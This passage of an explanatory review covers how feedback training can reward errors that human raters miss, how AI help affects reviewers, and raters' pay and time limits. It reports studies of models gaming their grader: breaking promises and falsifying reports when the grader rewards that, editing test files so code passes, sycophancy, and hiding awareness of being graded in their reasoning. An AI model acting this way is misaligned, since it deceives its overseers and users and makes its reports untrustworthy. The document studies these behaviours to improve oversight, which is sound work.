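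The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming prompts had also lost some text, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the programming result. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team, who said that many companies shorten texts in training and that real reviewers can't check a long article in a few minutes either.

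The 2024 study still shows that people approved more errors from those particular models. Its reading results are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and its programming result is somewhat stronger evidence. The rerun suggests that training can make a model more accurate when the reward model has the evidence and the language model can find the right answer. Reviewers who must judge a long document from a summary are in a position closer to the original set-up. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has misled people in deployed products. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed how training on such feedback can go wrong.

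### Models that follow their grader

The selection effect can occur even if a model has no representation of its raters. But a model could also learn what its grader rewards and adjust its behaviour to match, which researchers call *reward-seeking*. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends.

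Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the automatic grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

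gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A.

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The documents had to give the grader and users conflicting preferences, because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might have adopted it because it assumed users wanted the same thing.

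The researchers applied this test to four versions from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had received no safety training. They also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, with fictional EU laws on coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training in all three comparisons. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

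The team also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. In one condition, the model learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, it learned the opposite. An early version broke its promise in 40% of cases under the first condition and 24% under the second. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

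A reviewer who saw the late version keep its promise would therefore learn little about what it would do under a different grader. The researchers used an automatic grader, but a human reviewer could create the same problem if the model can infer what the reviewer checks. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. When the researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, it usually identified that party, but it was least reliable for the model trained to please users.

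Developers may be able to exploit this sensitivity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) added labels to the training data indicating how strict the model's evaluator was, then used the strict label during testing. The model agreed with false claims 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. The method worked well in six of nine runs, but the model remained sycophantic in the other three.

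### Judging by outcomes

One way to stop rewarding false impressions is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a language model playing the customer. The customer rated one chatbot as soon as the conversation ended, and the other only after learning whether the product met their requirements. The researchers then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots.

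Right after the conversation, people rated the chatbots almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the other. Once they knew whether their purchase was suitable, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. Immediate ratings of the first chatbot did not correlate significantly with how well its customers had done. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating to more than 80%, but in a shopping test also increased vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

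Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the outcomes, so they did not have to wait for real purchases. The simulation can be imperfect as long as it does not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, because then the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

Outcomes work best as a standard when they are quick and clear, such as whether a program runs or a product lacks a feature. Even then, the check can miss errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a model's code earned a reward by passing a basic set of tests but failed a more thorough set. About half of these programs were actually wrong. The untrained model had already made the same kinds of errors, and doubling the length of training did not make them more common. In that experiment, the faulty tests rewarded existing mistakes without leading the model to search increasingly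 for new ones.

Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing tests without checking how they passed. Both had learned to alter the test files. One had also become much more responsive to the grader's preferences, with its average gap on one coding style rising from 33 to 86 percentage points. The other model's gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

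Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure. Kazeev and Phan favour measures fixed in advance, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers, but acknowledge that people may disagree about which result matters. They add that outcome-based training can reward well-meant deception. If exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to take it, a model judged only by their recovery will learn to exaggerate. They would therefore make honesty a fixed constraint, so that a model could not sacrifice honesty for better results.

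Many outcomes arrive too late, or depend on too many other things, to be useful for judging a model's advice. Suppose good advice from a model raises a small business's chance of surviving five years from 50% to 55%. A trial would need roughly 1,600 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the model would be obsolete before the results came in. A simulation could produce results sooner, but Liang and colleagues warn that a simple one may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

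### Checking the process and informing the judge

When the result is unavailable or easy to fake, reviewers can examine how the model did the task. This works well if the steps leave a record and the reviewer knows what legitimate work looks like. For example, anyone who looked at the list of changed files would have seen that Redwood's models had altered their tests.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that the model was aware of a grader but had not said so. If the developer rewards reasoning that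 looks good to reviewers, training will select the reasoning for their approval, as it does the answers.

Better-informed raters address the cause of the problem because they no longer reward mistakes they can now recognise. In the worked example, heavy training would help rather than harm if raters could check the last fifth of the questions. But the information has to be balanced. In an experiment where half of an AI's answers were wrong, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people accepted many more wrong answers when they saw only arguments in the answer's favour, and did best when they saw both its merits and its faults. AI critics can supply such arguments, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training in which an AI model provides the feedback.

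Experts with enough time and access to the sources cost too much to rate everything, but they can check a random sample of the current model's answers. If they find errors in 19% of a sample of 300, the true error rate is likely to be between about 15% and 24%. This is often the best available check on advice whose results will take years to appear, although it can't reveal mistakes that the experts share with the raters. The developer should keep the experts' verdicts out of the training data, so that training doesn't favour errors that the experts miss. Repeatedly using those verdicts to choose between candidate models would also favour such errors, though more slowly, so each new round needs fresh questions and, where possible, different experts.

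## Giving reviewers help from another AI

A second AI system can supply some of the information that reviewers lack, for instance by looking up an answer's sources or searching a program for bugs. But the helper makes mistakes too, and reviewers who trust it may let through errors they would have caught alone. The main kinds of help differ in what the reviewer sees and when:

| Kind of help | What the reviewer sees, in order |
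|---|---|
| **Suggested verdict** | The work and the AI's verdict or probability together, then a form for the reviewer's own verdict |
| **List of possible faults** | The work, then points to check, usually without an overall verdict |
| **Debate** | A question with two possible answers, then arguments from two models that defend opposite sides |
| **Routing** | Only the cases on which the AI is uncertain, with or without its estimate |

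*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output where the reviewer's own judgement would have been better. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and overlook evidence against it. Another is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Most experiments on these errors involve X-rays, school marks or factual claims rather than chatbot answers, but their participants also have to decide when to overrule a machine.

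### Suggested verdicts

Suggestions can change reviewers' labels so much that the labels no longer measure the AI's performance. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, people tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. Some people worked alone, and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4.

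People who worked alone chose only 40% of GPT-4's tags. Those who saw its suggestions chose 81–87% of them, whether or not the suggestions were labelled as coming from an AI. They were no faster, but they felt more confident.

The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the people's tags, as a developer might when evaluating a model. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model adds tags that people did not choose or misses tags that they did. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. Llama, Meta's model, scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the equivalent comparison. But the two models' tags scored only 0.62 against each other, so each group of reviewers had moved towards a different standard.

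Some of the suggestions may have been good ideas that people had overlooked, since the task had no single right answer. But a developer who sees only the assisted labels can't tell whether they were. Suggestions also make reviewers agree with one another more, which raises kappa even if nobody has read more carefully. When GPT-4's tags were already highlighted, the share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%.

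Experts can leave an AI's mistake in place even when they can see the evidence. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were right, and the fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had.

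When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the mark was too lenient, they found no significant difference, but the estimate was imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.63 points less unfairness under the AI label to 0.41 points more.

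The label accounted for only part of the error. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, so even when checking a colleague's mark, teachers corrected only about half of a harsh error on average. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring.

Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, although the difference was smaller when it was harsh. They also gave these ratings only after choosing their own mark. Whatever the reason, employers should include some sentinel tasks where the AI is too harsh and some where it is too lenient, because a reviewer may be good at catching only one kind of error.

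Good advice doesn't always help either. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. Judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists'. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain.

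One reason is that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow is four times as common among them as among other patients. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the probability of disease at 50%. If the AI's prediction is also 50% because of the same shadow, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 50%. Counting the shadow twice would raise it to 80%. Even a sceptical radiologist who let the AI's prediction only double the odds would reach 67%. People can therefore give an AI's advice too little weight in general and still be misled by it.

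### Trusting the AI too little and checking less

The radiologists also took 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions, which doesn't suggest complacency. In another experiment, however, people gave the AI too little weight and also checked less. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers.

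Reviewers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%. But when the AI's confidence was high, they would have been right more often if they had simply followed its assessment.

This is possible because a reviewer decides both how much to check and how much to trust the result. Suppose an AI gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, but a reviewer takes a quick look and thinks it is false. If such quick impressions are right 60% of the time, the claim still has about an 86% chance of being true. A reviewer who checks too little and trusts the result too much, believing these impressions are right 95% of the time, will instead put the chance at 32% and reject the claim.

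The participants' answers fit this explanation. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. Checking less did little harm in this experiment. The effect was largest for statements the AI rated as probably false, where it made people's own information about 3 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer.

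The radiologists had a different bias: they distrusted the AI but were not overconfident in their own judgement. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better than amateurs do but be less open to advice. Two experiments are not enough to establish this, but they show that an employer should find out which mistake its reviewers are making. Publishing the AI's track record might help reviewers who distrust it, but not those who overrate themselves, since the fact-checkers were overconfident even though they saw the right answer after every statement.

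### Lists of faults and hints for research

A list of possible faults directs a reviewer's attention without telling them what to conclude. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. In the 2022 experiments, larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. A stronger critic may therefore not help overall if the system under review also improves.

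Newer models still miss subtle faults. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared two plans for machine-learning experiments that differed by a single planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws, and the order of the plans affected their choices. They also favoured plans with specific, conventional features, even when those features contained the flaw. Polish can mislead human raters too, so an AI critic may miss the same errors as the reviewer it is supposed to help.

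A shared list may also make reviewers think alike. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people scored a conference paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores are too few to show whether the critique caused the convergence, but the crowdworkers' tags converged similarly.

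The trial also had an AI read the conference reviewers' written comments and infer their scores, which it put at 6, 8, 6 and 8. Where a reviewer gave a 3 but the AI inferred a 6, either the reviewer justified the score poorly or the AI misread the comments. An editor can ask the reviewer which it was without showing them a verdict on the paper.

Hints about what to look up did not help in a larger experiment. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research. Those who did got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the others. Participants would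 have scored 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers.

On questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, people became more confident in its answer after researching the question. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence when reviewers don't know where one would appear, and the hints often didn't point them there. Specialists who looked at these questions thought only 39% of the hints were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

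Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI had outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged fewer messages with the AI were more often right. This suggests that some of them answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and copies the AI on the other questions, where it is right 75% of the time. The pair will score 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%, even though the person catches none of the AI's errors on those questions. As the questions get harder, the person can answer fewer of them, and the pair's advantage over the AI disappears.

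An employer can test for this with sentinel tasks on which the helper is wrong. Some should contain an error that the helper's list leaves out, and others should be correct work with an invented fault on the list. A reviewer who fails both kinds is relying on the list instead of checking the work.

### Two models arguing opposite sides

In a debate, each answer has an advocate with a reason to expose the other advocate's mistakes. The reviewer also doesn't have to know which answer the AI would have chosen, so they have no verdict to anchor on. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares two sets of 448 sessions in which people judged claims about Covid-19, one set with a debate and the other with a single AI adviser. People were more accurate after debates, including those who began sceptical of the scientific consensus. People with mainstream views who remained wrong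 gained more confidence from the single adviser than from a debate.

However, Recchia and colleagues point out that earlier experiments compared debate with an adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a capable model that chose its own answer would usually be right. They knew of no published test in which human judges using a method like debate had done better than judges advised by a frontier model free to choose its answer. In their own pilot with 192 people, those who talked to GPT-3.5 got 69% of the answers right. Those who also saw one argument for each side got 73%, which was no better than the 75% the model got on its own.

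AI judges were a poor substitute for people in these experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, judged less accurately after hearing either a debate or a single adviser. After hearing a single adviser, it switched from right to wrong in 11.5% of cases and from wrong to right in only 3.7%. A developer who tested a debate format only on such a judge could reject one that helps people, and success with an AI judge wouldn't show that the format helps people.

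Human judges also have weaknesses. According to AISI's agenda on cognitive science, OpenAI's early studies with human debaters found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous wording or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Cross-examination was a proposed remedy for the ambiguity, but later experiments with people have not used it. Judging may also get harder as models become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four fell as the system under review became stronger.

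### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Instead of trying to improve a reviewer's response to advice, an employer can let the AI decide the cases on which it is confident and send people the rest. The fact-checking team tested this *selective automation* in a second experiment with new participants:

| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **People decide everything, without the AI's estimate** | 68.9% |
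| **People decide everything, with the AI's estimate** | 72.3% |
| **People decide everything, with one of three broad estimates** | 72.5% |
| **The AI decides everything** | 73.3% |
| **The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate** | 74.7% |
| **The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with its estimate** | 74.9% |

In the version with estimates, the AI decided a case if it put the probability that the statement was true below 33% or above 69%. Showing people its estimates on the remaining cases made almost no difference, because uncertain estimates contain little information. When people had to decide every case, seeing the estimates helped, though a simple label of "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" would probably have been enough.

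*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result. Sending an AI fact-checker's less confident cases to human raters raised accuracy by 3% over the AI alone. Giving the raters search results and evidence did not improve accuracy further in that test. Showing them the AI's full output, including its reasoning, verdict and confidence, made the results worse.

The benefit shrinks as the AI improves. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues used their participants' earlier behaviour to predict the results of pairing people with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. Sending the 14% of statements on which it was least certain to people would raise this only to 86.7%, while letting people decide every case while seeing Sol's estimates would lower it to 83.0%. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than these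 figures, because when the researchers checked 20 statements on which it disagreed with the official label, 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous.

Selective automation depends on the AI's confidence being *calibrated*, meaning that statements it rates as 90% likely are true about 90% of the time. The researchers calibrated GPT-4o's raw scores by sorting them into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. This requires a large set of cases with known answers, and the employer needs to repeat it when the AI or the kind of work changes.

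Routing also hides the errors that matter most to a reviewer of AI, which are the ones the AI makes confidently. People should therefore check a random sample of the automated cases without seeing the AI's verdict. If they check 300 and find no errors, the error rate across all the automated cases is probably below 1%, provided the reviewers can recognise the errors.

### Judging first and seeing the AI's view second

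The AI and the reviewer can also judge every case without seeing each other's verdicts. If they agree, the verdict stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated this procedure with 10 existing datasets, mostly on medical images, online reviews and misinformation, and compared it with showing one person the AI's advice.

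Separate judgements were more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. Part of the gain came from extra labour, since the procedure needed a second person in 22–49% of cases. Another part came from people's reluctance to change their minds. When correct AI advice contradicted what people already thought, they accepted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

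But the procedure was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 12 percentage points less accurate than people who received advice. Those who disagreed with wrong advice kept their own correct view 80% of the time, while the second person overruled a wrong AI in only 47% of disagreements, perhaps because cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. If the first person and the AI made the same mistake, the second person never reviewed the case. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. An employer that wants accurate decisions might choose it on this evidence, but one that uses reviewers mainly to catch the AI's errors should compare catch rates first.

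A cheaper version has the same reviewer judge twice. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document assessment tool that shows reviewers the AI's assessment only after they have completed their own. It then displays the two side by side, with excerpts from the document to support the AI's claims, and reviewers can flag faulty reasoning.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's view does not guarantee a better final answer. In the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists read each X-ray alone before seeing the AI's prediction, and another 33 read the same cases with and without it on separate occasions. Across the two groups, the predictions made radiologists less accurate on cases where they had been confident that disease was absent. The system should therefore save the reviewer's first verdict and record any change. The employer can then count how often the AI's view corrected a mistake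 and how often it caused one, and stop showing it for the kinds of case where it does more harm than good.

Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's view makes the most sense when an independent verdict is valuable in itself, such as when measuring catch rates, evaluating a model or deciding whether to release it. It requires a full judgement on every case, and reviewers who know that the AI's view is coming may need a bonus for independent work to take the first judgement seriously. When there are many routine cases whose answers can be checked later, automating those the AI is confident about is cheaper and probably at least as accurate, and it frees people to work on the uncertain cases and the random sample. If the AI's confidence has not been tested against known answers, the employer cannot safely decide which cases to automate, and people should judge first.

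## Setting reviewers' time limits, pay and bonuses

Reviewers need enough time to check an answer and a reason to spend that time checking. Contract raters often lack both, because many work under a time limit and lose money if they exceed it. Employers can change these terms, and some also offer bonuses for accuracy or independent work. But a badly designed bonus may reward reviewers for appearing to check answers, whether or not they do.

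### What raters earn

Developers buy ratings from two main kinds of firm. The research organisation SOMO explains that outsourcing firms such as Appen and TELUS Digital typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service, while platforms such as Mercor and Scale AI offer projects or single tasks to a large online pool of workers.

Pay varies widely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 US data workers by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that the contractor GlobalLogic paid generalist raters of Google's AI from $16 an hour, and "super raters" with advanced degrees $20 or more for the same kind of work. Workers whom GlobalLogic hired through staffing agencies received about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. CBS News' *Workers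 are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that Mercor says it pays $105 an hour on average, and that generalists who look for errors in AI output get $50.

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each per day, or less than an hour and a half of work at the average rate. Unpaid waiting also lowers earnings. In the union's survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for that time. Someone who works the median 29 paid hours a week at the median $15 an hour, and waits another eight hours unpaid, earns about $11.80 an hour.

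Some projects pay less for checking than for other work. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who wrote mathematics questions for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but reviewing other people's questions, which made up half the tasks, paid $25. The friend also earned nothing for a question that the model answered correctly too quickly, however long it had taken to write. That rule gives writers a reason to submit ambiguous questions or mark correct answers as wrong, and the lower-paid reviewers are supposed to stop this.

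### Timers and unpaid work

In the union's survey, 69% of workers had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at Telus described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Someone who took ten minutes was paid for five. Another Telus rater reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, a rater who took ten minutes on each of these checks would earn $7 an hour.

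Other projects paid nothing for a task that ran over its time limit. A former Outlier worker said that a task with a one-hour limit expired when the hour was up, so a person who needed 61 minutes lost the whole fee. On another project, workers had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and went unpaid if they failed. Two hours of unsuccessful attacks are useful evidence for the developer, but only a tester who reports misbehaviour gets paid. Testers therefore have a reason to exaggerate minor faults and to avoid the most robust systems.

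Time limits can also change after a project starts. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes Victoria, a communications expert who evaluated AI output for a leading laboratory through a broker. The client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and workers lost their pay for assignments that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, and Victoria's billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in total over the last two weeks. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included failing to pay for waiting time and misclassifying its workers as contractors.

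The pressure to work fast may come from competition between contracting firms. One contractor on Google projects recalled a manager telling raters to work faster or lose their jobs, because the firm had not yet won the project. Google told Fraizer that GlobalLogic's parent company, Hitachi, was responsible for its workers' conditions. A developer that lets its contractors set time limits may therefore get quick ratings because it chose the cheapest bid, even if nobody at the developer asked for speed.

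Sometimes the instructions themselves call for a light check. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes Google's guidelines for rating its earlier chatbot, Bard. In some cases, raters were to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, without a "rigorous fact check". One training example concerned the dosage of a blood pressure drug. A rater who approved a wrong dose after a quick search would have been following the instructions, so the remedy would be to change the instructions.

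In September 2025, the Guardian published an investigation into the working conditions of Google's raters. Tangermann recounts in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* that one rater felt pressure to work faster while dealing with information on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that its quality raters help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

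Even if that is correct, rushed ratings can still do harm, because raters who miss errors make a system look better than it is, which may affect the decision to release it. Google's reply also may not apply to everyone who does this work. Ricardo Levario, one of GlobalLogic's first super raters, told Fraizer about rewriting AI responses and drafting instructions used to train Google's products.

### Losing a project without warning

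More than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products said they lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Workers alleged that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. A worker interviewed by bianet had spent two years on a project for Yandex, the Russian search company, when the whole team of 30 learned by email that the project was over. Tangermann reports in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* that Mercor dropped thousands of contractors in 2025, then rehired them for a similar project at much lower pay.

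These practices can waste experience. When a rater leaves after months of learning how a rule applies to difficult cases, that knowledge is lost and the replacement has to start again. Raters also learn little from an unexplained penalty. In the union's survey, 31% of workers had been suspended at some point, and only 14% considered the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. Raters who don't know what triggers a suspension may give the score they expect others to give, to be safe, which would make their ratings agree more but contain less information.

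GlobalLogic also made it harder for content moderators to learn. Fraizer reports that after a union campaign, the company forbade them to ask one another too many questions, while expecting them to be 97% accurate. Stopping raters from discussing an item before they judge it can be justified, because it keeps their verdicts independent, but they still need somebody to ask when the rule is unclear.

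### What workers' accounts can show about quality

Workers' testimony is good evidence that some reviewers aren't paid for work past the time limit, because workers at several firms described this independently and they know what they were paid. Their accounts also suggest how such practices might affect ratings. But they don't measure how many more errors tired or hurried raters miss, because nobody in these accounts compared the ratings with known answers.

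The survey's percentages may not apply to the whole industry. The union and TechEquity recruited people through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted workers with complaints, and the union has an interest in the results. The report's headline claim that 87% of workers regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training is also misleading, because the figure appears to include everyone who did not answer "never". In the detailed results, 46% said this happened at least weekly and another 37% said at least monthly.

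More than 60% of workers at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time, and 33% did so frequently every week. If raters skip long or difficult answers, most of the ratings on those answers will come from people willing to rush, and the developer will have its worst data on the answers that most need careful review. Employers could check their own records for this problem.

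An employer can measure the effect of a timer by randomly giving some raters five minutes and others ten on tasks with planted errors. It would need about 330 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 65% to 75%, and more if a few raters did most of the ratings. At $15 an hour, the extra five minutes cost $1.25 per rating. The same money would buy a second five-minute rating from another rater. A second rating would help if raters miss different errors, but not if the errors take longer than five minutes to find.

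### When accepting the AI's answer pays

Overreliance can be a rational response to a rater's pay. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a reviewer who can either accept an AI's answer or work out the case alone, which takes effort. A reviewer who wants the best return will accept the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − effort cost / stakes.

Here P_AI is the probability that the AI is right, and P_H is the probability that the reviewer would be right without the AI. The stakes are the reward for a correct answer plus the penalty for a wrong one.

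Suppose a reviewer earns 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and would give up 0.2 to avoid the effort of working alone. A reviewer who would be right 85% of the time can expect 0.85 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.5 from working alone. Accepting the AI's advice, which is right 75% of the time, brings 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the reviewer gains nothing by doing the work. If the reviewer accepts the advice in 100 such cases, the employer can expect 25 errors instead of 15, even though the reviewer knew exactly how reliable the AI was.

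The stakes in this formula are the reviewer's own, so they can be low even when a wrong dosage could injure a patient, if the injury brings no loss to the reviewer. Unpaid overruns raise the effort cost, which lowers the threshold for accepting advice. For someone who earns $15 an hour, five unpaid minutes are worth $1.25. If a correct verdict is worth $5 more to that person than a wrong one, the threshold drops by 1.25 / 5, or 25 percentage points. A reviewer who would be right 85% of the time would then accept advice that is right only 60% of the time.

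An employer can make checking less burdensome for reviewers by paying them for time over the limit or by making errors easier to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that overreliance fell to zero on average among people who saw the explanations that made the AI's mistakes most obvious, although this result was exploratory. Tying more pay to accuracy also helps, but it becomes very expensive when the AI is rarely wrong, a problem known as incentive collapse.

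Holstein and colleagues propose a third option, a bonus for reviewers who work alone and get the right answer. The condition for accepting the AI's answer then becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (bonus × P_H − effort cost) / stakes.

The bonus exactly offsets the effort when it equals the effort cost divided by P_H. In the example, that is 0.2 / 0.85, or about 0.24. A bonus of 0.5 would be too large, because the reviewer would work alone even when the AI was right 96% of the time.

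Setting the right bonus is difficult because the employer can't observe how burdensome a reviewer finds the effort, which varies between people and tasks. The formula also assumes that reviewers know their own accuracy. The fact-checkers in the previous section overrated their information, so they might reject good advice even without a bonus.

### An experiment with two kinds of bonus

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. The researchers chose ten images on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which both did equally well. Participants saw each image with the AI's answer and its confidence. They could accept the answer or move to another screen that hid the answer and choose a category themselves.

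One group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat 3p bonus if they chose to work alone. The third also earned 3p, but its bonus was 6p and applied only when the AI's confidence was below 50%. The maximum payment was £1.80 in every group.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's answer without own work** | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
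| **Same, where people usually do better** | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| **Same, where the AI usually does better** | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| **Chose to work alone but gave the AI's answer** | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| **Accuracy** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| **Images completed** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept the AI's answer less often, though by less than the figures in the top row imply. The researchers gave more weight to participants with extreme habits, such as never accepting the AI's answer. As a result, the flat-bonus group's overall figure of 13.0% is lower than its figure for any of the three kinds of image. Simple averages across the three kinds are about 48% without a bonus, 21% with the flat bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

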